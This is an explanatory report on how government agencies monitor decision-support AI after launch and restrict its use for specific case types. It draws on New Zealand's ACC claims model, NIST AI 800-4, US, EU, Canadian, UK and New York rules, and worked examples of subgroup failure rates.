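# Monitoring government decision-support AI after deployment and limiting its use in specific types of case

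## What decision-support AI does in government and why it is monitored after launch

Decision-support AI is software whose output informs an official's decision about a case without formally making it. Government agencies use it in benefits, injury insurance, immigration, policing and other work where staff must read many files and decide each one. The official remains responsible for the decision and may override the software's suggestion by deciding differently.

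Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how the tool performs and how staff use it after launch. Agencies do this because a tool that passed its tests can still fail on real cases, and may fail far more often in one type of case than in others. An agency that finds such a weakness can limit the tool's use in that type of case and keep using it elsewhere.

### What the official receives

The simplest way to sort these tools is by what they give the official. Some tools write summaries, condensing a long file or an interview into about a page, as the UK Home Office's tools for asylum caseworkers do. A summary typically fails by leaving out a fact, which is hard to notice because the official reads the summary instead of the full material.

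A search answer uses policy documents or internal guidance to answer a question from staff. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's state insurer for injuries, planned to provide such answers in its contact centre. ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Agent Copilot* describes an assistant that queries an internal knowledge base.

A risk score estimates how likely or how large something is. An older ACC model, which the agency describes in *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster*, estimated which injured people would need a phone call, what sort of case owner should help them and how long a claim would last. A match links two records that may belong to the same person, such as a photograph taken at a border and one already on file. A flag marks a case for attention.

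Software that grants or stops a payment with no official involved falls outside the definition. New Zealand also has such tools, and in June 2026 officials there defended their use for some benefit decisions, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). Some tools, such as ACC's newest, are harder to classify than the definition suggests.

### ACC's claims model

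ACC uses a model named HICO, short for "Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes", to pick out injury claims for review. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes the model based on internal documents that ACC released. A large language model processes medical notes, letters from health providers, imaging and transcripts of check-in conversations. The claims it screens are for minor injuries, such as sprains and strains, and come from people who have received weekly compensation for 50 days or more. A case manager reviews each flagged claim and may refer it to a clinical adviser.

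ACC does not use the tool for serious injuries, mental injuries or what it calls sensitive claims. This is a use restriction, a rule that limits whether or how staff may use a tool's output in a type of case. ACC set this restriction at the outset, which is different from restricting a tool already in use because its results were bad.

ACC tested three versions in a trial that began in October 2025. The first flagged roughly 80% of claims for potential suspension, and staff who checked those flags found them to be false alarms. The version ACC chose flagged about half. When staff picked claims for review by hand, clinical advisers recommended suspending payments in about 15% of them. With HICO, the share rose to 23.5%.

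ACC says the tool only makes an old task more efficient. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) quotes ACC's deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, as saying that ACC has always reviewed active claims and that humans still make every decision. HICO had flagged about 2,100 claims since the middle of the year. Half of the reviews led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but Frampton could not say how many cases fell into each category.

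The trial documents fit that account less well. They show that the model was set up to sort each claim into "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess", and they list a higher share of suspensions as a goal. A "suspend" label is closer to a recommendation than to a neutral pointer. ACC also redacted the model's instructions, so outsiders cannot examine the criteria it was given. A year earlier, the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) had reported that ACC's minister had instructed the agency to reduce the number of long-term claims.

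HICO can explain little of the steep rise in suspension letters that critics connect with it. ACC sent 26,305 letters in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The number had already doubled in 2025, when the tool was at most a few months into its trial, and 2,100 flagged claims are few compared with 68,147 letters. Frampton attributes much of the increase to ACC sending the letter on more occasions, such as when a medical certificate expires.

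These figures don't show whether HICO flags the right claims. The rise from 15% to 23.5% measures yield, and it would look the same whether advisers had ended more claims correctly or had ended some of them wrongly. Someone has to review the files to find out which happened.

### How reviewers mark an output

In a quality review, a qualified person compares the AI output, or the decision, with the full case file. The main result is the failure rate, the share of reviewed outputs with an error or omission serious enough to matter to the decision. Minor errors, such as a misspelt street name, do not count. If reviewers read 200 summaries and find that 10 omit or misstate a fact relevant to the claim, the failure rate is 5%.

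Systems that flag or match cases can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a claim that needed no review. A false negative is a claim that needed review but was not flagged, such as that of an injured worker who should have received more rehabilitation but whose file nobody opened. ACC's published figures cover only the claims that HICO flagged, so they do not measure false negatives. The number of false positives depends on what makes a review worthwhile. Half the flags were false positives if a review is worthwhile only when it changes an entitlement, but fewer were if confirming that the support is right also has value.

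That ambiguity is about the reference answer (engineers call it ground truth), which is the judgement that reviewers treat as correct when they mark an output. If two doctors disagree on whether a torn shoulder came from a fall or from age, the agency cannot mark the flag on that claim as right or wrong until it decides whose opinion counts.

Test results also become unreliable over time as the cases, the tool or its use change, which is called drift. For example, ACC lowered the threshold from 70 days on compensation in the trial to 50 days in live use, which brought in newer claims for which the trial had produced no results. A supplier's update to the underlying model can also make earlier results unreliable, even if the agency changes no settings.

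The last concept, automation bias, is an official's tendency to accept a machine's output, as when a case manager with forty flagged files and a deadline agrees with the label and skips the imaging report. ACC listed over-reliance by staff among the risks of HICO, Bradley reports. The trial's procedure may have added to this risk, since staff who referred a claim had to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", wording that assumes the adviser sees no connection. ACC's public policy statement, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, relies on human oversight to check outputs and step in where necessary. Because of automation bias, an agency has to measure that oversight as well as require it. Agreement between officials and the tool is also a poor reference answer, because a team that approved every flag without reading it would produce a perfect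 score.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose an agency decides 50,000 cases with the help of AI summaries. Of these, 600 belong to one case type, meaning a class of cases that share some feature recorded in the file, such as claim category, language or legal basis. Summaries fail in 12% of those 600 cases and in 5% of the other 49,400. The overall failure rate is then

(600 × 0.12 + 49,400 × 0.05) ÷ 50,000 = (72 + 2,470) ÷ 50,000 = 5.08%.

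A manager who sees an overall failure rate of 5.08% on a monthly report has no reason to suspect a problem, though people in the small group face more than twice the risk of everyone else. The group makes up 1.2% of the caseload, so even a large deterioration barely changes the overall rate. If the group's failure rate doubled from 12% to 24%, the overall rate would be 5.23%.

The average failure rate can improve even when one type of claimant is markedly worse off. If a software update cut failures in the large group from 5% to 4.8% while failures in the small group rose from 12% to 20%, the overall rate would fall to 4.98% and the agency would record an improvement for that month.

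The remedy is to measure by case type, but small groups provide few cases to measure. ACC's analysis of the HICO trial found that the tool was fair across gender, age and ethnicity, though some age bands had too few claims to be certain. ACC postponed a fuller assessment until it had a larger sample.

### Testing, monitoring, evaluation and audit

Agencies check AI tools in several ways, and a good result from one kind of check does not replace the others. Pre-deployment testing takes place before launch, mostly under controlled conditions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use and that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Monitoring begins once the tool is in at least partial operation. ACC planned to try its contact-centre assistant in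 a laboratory, then with 30 users in the live system, and then with about 300, so by this definition monitoring should begin with the 30-user trial.

Evaluation measures whether the tool achieved what the agency wanted from it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* defines impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention had its intended effects. It does not cover technical testing. It recommends a randomised trial where feasible, giving the tool to randomly chosen staff so that a difference in results can be attributed to the tool. Without a trial, it is harder to tell whether the tool caused a change. With ACC's older predictive model, for example, the average time to set up weekly compensation fell from 11 days in June 2014 to 7 days in June 2017, but other things at ACC may also have changed in those three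 years.

A tool can do well in an evaluation and still fail one group badly. For example, it might save staff hours on most files but garble a few hundred. The UK guidance therefore calls for evaluators to check whether effects differ between groups. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* tells police forces that, alongside any evaluation of benefits, they should keep monitoring the risks they identified in early testing.

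An audit is an examination by someone independent of the team that runs the tool. The UK testing framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives operational teams the job of monitoring the system in production and external assessors, where there are any, the job of providing independent assurance. The distinction is not firmly settled, and at least one participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked how monitoring differs from an audit. A workable answer is that monitoring continues for as long as the tool runs, so that the agency can act on the results, while an auditor examines the tool at a particular time and may well check whether the monitoring took place.

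### NIST AI 800-4 and the obstacles to monitoring

The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, is an attempt to map this field. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, once the system is at least partly in operation. The report sets no rules, but the federal memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements on continuous monitoring for US agencies.

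The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations for a claims office.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of summaries that omit a decisive fact |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours in which the tool was slow or unavailable |
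| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often officials override a flag |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden text in an uploaded letter that alters the summary |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws, standards and directives? | Files that lack a required record of AI use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether one community loses support more often after launch |

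A weakness in one case type will usually turn up under functionality, and the human-factors results help to show whether officials catch it.

The report draws on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. One workshop had 33 federal specialists, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants. (These add up to 216, although the report puts the total above 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Because the organisers invited practitioners and worked from notes rather than recordings, the findings are good evidence of the kinds of difficulty people meet, but not of how common each one is. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI and gives less attention to older scoring models.

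Several of the barriers make it harder for an agency to find a type of case that the tool handles badly. Reference answers are often late, expensive or missing. Drift is hard to detect, and the report lists setting performance baselines, which would make changes visible, as a gap in current practice. Participants also asked for triggers, which are thresholds fixed in advance that oblige someone to start a review or make a correction. Monitoring costs money and needs qualified staff, who are hard for agencies to hire, and human reviewers may not keep pace as a tool spreads to more offices. Reading logs closely enough to find errors can intrude on privacy. If a supplier runs the model, the agency may be unable to see what has changed inside it.

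Participants also complained about what happens after monitoring detects a problem. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. An agency cannot answer either question by measuring more. It has to connect its measurements to its rules through five steps: evidence, finding, decision, restriction and check.

In the caseload of 50,000, the evidence would be reviewers' marks on a sample of files from the small group, compared with marks on the rest. The finding would be that summaries fail in that group more often than the agency accepts, with some indication of how certain this is. Someone with authority over the tool then has to decide how to respond and record the decision with a name and date. If they restrict the tool's use, officials handling those 600 cases might have to read the full interview or claim form, or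 the case-management software might hide the summary from them. A later check establishes whether staff have stopped relying on the summaries in those cases, and whether the tool has improved enough for the agency to lift the restriction.

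## Who must monitor and what the rules require after a bad finding

Most rules require somebody to monitor the tool, but they are much less definite about what must follow a bad result. If an agency finds that the tool's summaries fail in 12% of one group of cases and 5% of the rest, the rules may not make clear whether it has to do anything. The duty to act may fall on the agency, the company that supplied the tool, or both.

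The table compares five sets of rules. The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system, so a government agency is normally the deployer.

| Rule | Who monitors | What they must look for | Result that obliges action | Required action |
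|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights; changes in the system or its use | A missing safeguard, or performance below an "appropriate level" | Discontinue the AI function, or have a plan to do so |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Provider: continued compliance. Deployer: operation, judged by the instructions for use | Non-compliance, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls; deployer suspends use and reports |
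| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department | Unintended outcomes and breaches of law or human rights obligations | None named in the monitoring clause | None named in the monitoring clause |
| UK public sector equality duty | The public authority | Effects on people with protected characteristics, such as race or sex | None fixed | Give "due regard" to equality, continuously |
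| New York's LOADinG Act, 2024 text | The state agency | Discriminatory or biased outcomes, among other things | An assessment that finds such outcomes | Stop using the system and the information it produced |

### Which tools the US rules cover

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, set out the main US rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, services or safety.

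OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry, and translating material that directly informs an agency decision. The presumption applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency could argue that a summary falls outside it because officials also read the file. Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and that officer can reopen the question at any time.

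OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. But Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably is not high-impact. Whether that is right for a particular tool depends on how much staff rely on it. If a hiring manager with 300 applications reads only the 20 that the software ranked highest, the ranking was a principal basis for rejecting the other 280, however the agency classified the tool. Automation bias can therefore make a supporting tool high-impact after launch, and the agency would find out only by studying how staff use its output.

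### Monitoring "where feasible"

For high-impact uses, OMB requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible" to identify harm to the tool's performance and security, including effects that may break privacy or civil rights law. Its memorandum also requires agencies to design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the data or the context of use. This second requirement does not include the qualifier "where feasible".

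OMB does not define "feasible". On a strict reading, every agency needs a monitoring design, and only particular tests or reviews can be excused. An agency short of qualified reviewers could interpret the term more loosely and do very little. The memorandum sets no failure rate and no minimum frequency or sample size, and it does not require results to be broken down by case type. An agency could comply by reviewing a random sample of the 50,000 cases in the constructed caseload, but a sample of 500 would include only about six of the 600 cases in the smaller group, too few to reveal much about that group.

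M-25-21 replaced a more demanding memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which required human review at least once a year and after any significant modification, with renewed testing in real conditions. Someone not directly involved in developing or operating the system had to oversee that review. For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to check for significant differences in performance across demographic groups and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch. M-25-21 still covers unlawful discrimination through its references to civil rights law, but it dropped the requirement for yearly review and the explicit requirement to compare performance across groups.

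The two memoranda otherwise have much in common. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both to a decade of work by civil society, industry and academics, which led to the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and then to the 2024 memorandum. The next administration kept the required safeguards, though in a reduced form.

### When a federal agency must stop

M-25-21 contains two duties to stop using AI. The firmer one applies when a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a route for appeals. The agency must then "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the practices in place.

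A tool can meet all those conditions and still work badly. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level" until they have acted to comply with the memorandum. If they cannot properly mitigate the risk, they must stop using the AI. The agency decides what level is appropriate, and OMB does not require it to set a number in advance.

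Suppose that, in the constructed caseload, the agency's written limit allows summaries to fail in up to 6% of cases. The overall failure rate is 5.08%, so by that measure the tool is performing appropriately and the agency never has to use its plan to discontinue it, even though the failure rate in the small group is twice the limit. If the agency had applied the 6% limit to each case type, it would have had to act on the same reviews.

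The monitoring clause could also support limiting the tool's use, since it requires agencies to "implement appropriate mitigations" when they find adverse impacts. Withholding the summary in 600 cases would surely qualify, but so would an email reminding staff to take care, so the clause probably doesn't require agencies to withhold it.

OMB states that its memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. People harmed by a decision therefore cannot use the memorandum alone to make an agency comply, and have to rely on an appeal or on other law.

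### Who holds the authority in a US agency

The Chief AI Officer must set up processes for measuring, monitoring and evaluating high-impact AI, and must oversee compliance. The officer also tracks high-impact uses centrally. OMB makes the same person responsible for promoting AI adoption. Combining these roles has a practical advantage, because someone who knows the tools and has influence with senior management can get a faulty one fixed. But an officer whose success depends on wider use has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

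OMB requires agency heads to enable trained and accountable officials, at the lowest appropriate level, to identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risk of each use. A named person signs the impact assessment to accept that risk. In a claims office, that person could be the head of the unit that decides the claims, who could limit the tool's use without waiting for a department-wide board.

The independent reviewer works inside the agency, must not have been involved in developing the AI, and examines the impact assessment for concerns or gaps. The agency has to include any comments from the reviewer in the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk, who can still sign. OMB wants the review to happen before anyone accepts the risk. Agencies must update the assessment periodically, but the reviewer doesn't have to examine a fresh sample of live outputs. M-25-21 places no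 direct duties on suppliers. OMB encourages agencies to seek contract terms on monitoring, so a supplier's obligations depend on what the agency negotiated.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to choose. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months, so a long trial in several offices could affect many claimants before the full duties apply.

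A waiver is a written decision that excuses a particular AI use from a required safeguard. After a risk assessment of the specific system, the Chief AI Officer may grant a waiver if the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power. Each waiver needs a new certification every year, and the officer must reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly.

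Agencies must also disclose waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. It also set 3 April 2026 as the date for publishing a summary of each active waiver with its justification. If an agency withholds an AI use from the public, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

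A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a prohibition is not a rule if an official can switch it off. He also objected that the directive provides for no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

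The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so its conditions on waiving the minimum practices should still bind the department. The new power matters most for protections the department added itself, which OMB's reporting rules may not cover.

### What the US public can see

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. For each fully deployed high-impact use, OMB asks a multiple-choice question about whether a process exists for ongoing monitoring. The form has no field for failure rates, differences between groups, or limits the agency has placed on the tool. An agency that has reviewed 3,000 files by claim type and an agency with a procedure nobody has used could both answer yes.

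Tools that an agency does not class as high-impact can be even less visible. OMB lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" and searching for agency information with a knowledge retrieval system. If an agency reported a case-file summariser or policy search tool this way, the tool would have no individual published entry.

OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21. Its list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes no title indicating that M-25-21 was amended or replaced. In its December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB advised agencies to check free open-source models against M-25-21 before using them, so it was treating the earlier requirements as still in force.

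### The European Union divides the work

The AI Act puts legal duties on the supplier as well as the agency, but most of those duties are not yet in force for the tools discussed here. The original starting date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include eligibility for public benefits, law enforcement, and the examination of asylum and visa applications. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

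Articles 20 and 26 are in the postponed part of the Act. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in a different chapter, which applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But the articles on high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027, because the test for what counts as high-risk is also postponed. Older tools may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities and their suppliers until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance.

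Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Once the duties apply, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to issue guidance and a template for that plan. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions for use and to report relevant information to the provider.

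If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator. The definition of risk in Article 79 comes from product safety law. A system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose.

The provider then has to investigate the causes, with the deployer where appropriate. Separately, if a provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The regulator can investigate under Article 79 and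 order corrective action, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If that fails, the regulator can prohibit or restrict the system on the national market.

This arrangement involves both sides because neither can see everything. The supplier can examine the model and may hear from dozens of customers, but it usually cannot open their case files. The agency has the files but may not know about a recent software update. One weakness is that the agency monitors by reference to instructions the supplier wrote. If those instructions don't cover interviews conducted through an interpreter, Article 26(5) gives the agency no specific reason to sample those interviews.

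An agency also becomes the provider if it builds its own tool or repurposes a general-purpose assistant to assess benefit claims. In the second case, the omnibus requires the original supplier to cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving targeted access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so an agency that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties without the supplier's help.

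Supervision may also be divided. If one company made both the underlying model and the finished claims tool, the European Union's AI Office, part of the Commission, will generally supervise that company, while a national regulator supervises the agency. Exceptions include systems that police or border authorities provide themselves. The AI Office must notify the national regulator before restricting a tool on that country's market.

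Some decision-support tools will be exempt from the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III category is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. A supplier might describe a summariser this way. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles individuals, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and give it to authorities on request. If a summariser left out information and an official refused a claim as a result, that would be good evidence against the supplier's description, but only if someone noticed the omission.

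Checking whether a tool fails one ethnic group more often may require data on ethnicity, which European privacy law protects closely. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends that permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers, so an agency can run the comparison itself where this is strictly necessary.

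### Canada's monitoring duty has no stopping point

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. The directive can therefore cover decision-support AI, and a federal department cannot avoid it merely by having an official sign the decision.

Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule to guard against unintended results and check that the system complies with the programme's legislation, human rights obligations and the directive. Before launch, they rate the system's likely impact on a four-level scale. Systems above the lowest level need review by a suitable expert, who may come from another public body, a university or a specialist firm. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

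Canada therefore brings in outside expertise more readily than M-25-21 does, but mainly at the start. The monitoring clause doesn't set a failure rate at which a department must respond, or say what the response must be. A department that found the 12% group would probably have to act if the errors breached human rights law. Otherwise, it would have only a record of an unintentional outcome and a general duty to guard against it.

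The directive also requires departments to update their impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. Removing one type of claim from a tool changes its scope, so the department can record that limit in the updated assessment.

### The United Kingdom relies on a general equality duty

No UK statute sets monitoring requirements for government AI in general. The closest thing to a binding duty is section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The Court of Appeal applied it to a decision-support tool in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020).

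South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The software flagged possible matches, and an officer decided whether to approach the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the court found that the force had breached its duty by never doing enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex.

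The court rejected two of the force's arguments, and agencies still make versions of both. The first was that the manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court understood why a company would do this, but held that the equality duty belongs to the public authority, which cannot delegate it. The second was that an officer checked each match. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces. The monitoring data also had a gap. The software almost immediately deleted the images of people it did not match, so nobody could establish the racial and gender make-up of everyone scanned, which is needed to compare error rates between groups.

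The duty under section 149 continues after launch, so an equality assessment done before launch will not satisfy it indefinitely. The duty governs how an authority considers equality but does not require a particular result. An authority that finds a higher failure rate for one ethnic group, considers it seriously and keeps the tool with extra checks may satisfy section 149, but it could still lose a claim for indirect discrimination under other parts of the same Act. A bad finding therefore carries legal risk when the affected group is defined by a protected characteristic. People whose cases involve an old claim form or a scanned document have no such protection unless that feature correlates with race, disability or another protected characteristic.

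Government guidance covers more but is not binding, so a department breaks no statute merely by ignoring it. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and to plan for monitoring, including for drift and bias.

Data protection law has firmer rules on automated decisions, but they may not cover decision support. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. An official who reads a summary, thinks about the claim and decides is meaningfully involved, even if the summary left out the fact that mattered, so the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. They would apply only if an agency could show that its officials were approving outputs without thought.

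In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar EU provision more broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This reasoning applies better to risk scores than to summaries, because a summary contains no conclusion for the official to adopt.

### New York's duty to cease use

New York State adopted a much more direct rule in the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which became law in December 2024. As enacted, the act required state agencies to assess covered systems at least every two years and before material changes. If an assessment found that a system produced discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced.

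The second half of that duty is unusual. An agency that had scored 10,000 people with a biased tool could not keep the scores after switching the tool off. But the clause set no threshold for bias, and almost any tool measured across enough groups will show some difference. An agency that expects a finding of bias to end the whole programme has a reason to commission an assessment that is unlikely to find bias.

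Legislators amended the act early in 2025 and may have removed this duty. They appear to have replaced much of the act with an inventory of state AI systems and disclosure rules for employment tools. It is safer to treat the 2024 clause as an example of drafting than as current law.

### Rules for whole systems and findings about a few cases

Most of these rules apply to a whole system or use. OMB's requirement to discontinue applies to an "AI functionality" within a high-impact "use case". A European deployer must suspend the system. New York agencies had to stop using their systems altogether. Canada's directive also applies to the system as a whole.

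The rules do mention groups of people, but mainly in the duties to look for problems. The US memorandum, since replaced, required comparisons between demographic groups. The AI Act requires instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how a system performs for specific groups, and Article 27 requires many public deployers to identify which categories of people it may harm. The UK equality duty is entirely about groups. Older, general statutes can sometimes be stricter about a particular group, as the Supreme Court of Canada showed in *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a case about risk tools used on Indigenous prisoners. But almost all of these are groups of people, and a tool may instead fail on a type of case, such as handwritten forms or claims under one legal provision.

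The size of the remedy affects whether anyone uses it. If each summary in the constructed caseload saves an official 20 minutes, suspending the tool everywhere would add about 16,700 hours of staff work, while suspending it for only the 600 cases would add 200. A manager who believes the rule requires suspending the tool everywhere will look hard for reasons to call the finding inconclusive.

There are still reasonable arguments for writing rules that cover whole systems. Legislators cannot predict which case types will go wrong. A regulator can more easily verify that a tool is off than that staff ignore it in 1.2% of cases. The fault may also affect groups other than the one in which reviewers found it, and turning the tool off entirely protects claimants whose cases nobody has sampled yet. These arguments are strongest when the agency does not know why the tool failed.

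An agency or provider that knows a tool has a fault in one type of case can usually restrict the tool's use for that type alone. A US agency can treat such a restriction as one of its "appropriate mitigations". In the EU, once the duties apply, the provider can rewrite the instructions for use to exclude that case type. Deployers must follow the instructions, so the exclusion would bind every agency that uses the tool, including those that never looked for the fault.

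## Dividing the caseload into types and collecting evidence on each

An agency can limit a tool's use in one type of case only after it has sorted its cases into types and closely reviewed enough cases of each type. Agencies design their case-management systems for other purposes, such as routing files and making payments. A reviewer who picks files without a plan will mostly pick cases of the most common types.

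### Choosing the features

A case type should depend on features that are already in the file when the tool runs. For example, an agency could use "claims with an interview through an interpreter" if staff record the interpreter when they book the interview. It could not restrict the tool's use on "claims that the agency later lost on appeal", because nobody can identify those claims when the software summarises them. Staff also have to record the feature reliably. If they tick the interpreter box for only half of these interviews, the remaining claims will be counted under another type, making differences between the types harder to detect.

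There should also be a reason, usually based on how the tool works, to expect it to fail more often or differently on that type of case. For example, an interview through an interpreter involves two languages, and the transcript can confuse the interpreter's words with the claimant's. The first letter of a claimant's surname gives no such reason. A legal duty can also justify dividing cases. A British authority with a duty to consider race and sex should compare results by race and sex even if its engineers expect no difference.

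Finally, the type needs enough cases to measure. The claims office in the earlier examples decides 50,000 claims a year with the help of AI summaries, and it could sort them like this:

| Type | Claims a year | What the tool summarises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | Online form only |
| B | 12,000 | Online form and medical reports |
| C | 5,000 | Scanned paper form |
| D | 2,400 | Interview in the office's working language |
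| E | 600 | Interview through an interpreter |

Some claims fit two descriptions, such as a paper claim followed by an interview through an interpreter. To assign each claim to exactly one type, the office needs to check the types in a fixed order. It could check for type E first, then D, C and B, and put everything else in A.

As before, summaries fail in 12% of type E claims and 5% of the others, though the office doesn't know this yet. Suppose it had merged D and E into one type, "claims with an interview". That type would have 192 failures in 3,000 claims, or 6.4%, which looks only a little worse than the rest. If the office still withheld summaries from the whole group, it would also lose them in the 2,400 type D claims, where they fail no more often than usual. At 20 minutes each, that would waste 800 hours of staff time a year.

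Types can also be too narrow, leaving too few reviewed files in each to estimate its failure rate reliably. Suppose the office split type E by language into 20 types of 30 claims each and reviewed ten claims per language. Even if the true failure rate were 12% in every language, about five or six languages would show no failures, and about two would show three or more, an apparent failure rate of at least 30%. A manager could easily restrict the tool in some languages and not others because of chance differences. It is safer to keep type E whole, record the language of each reviewed file, and split the type later if failures cluster in certain languages and a fresh sample confirms the pattern.

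Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), ran into this problem with a tool that sorts work-permit applications from young people in more than 35 countries and territories. IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* compared how the tool sorted applications from the ten countries with the most applications, each of which had more than 500. It left out the other countries because their samples were too small to support firm conclusions, so the comparison excluded about one in eight applications. The same analysis used about 151,000 applications from two earlier seasons to check for differences by gender and age. Pooling the seasons might have allowed it to compare some of the smaller countries too.

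### Canada's visa triage

IRCC also runs one of the better documented schemes for treating types of case differently. Since 2018 it has used software to sort visitor visa applications, beginning with online applications from China and India. It extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada after the software had handled more than a million (IRCC, 2022).

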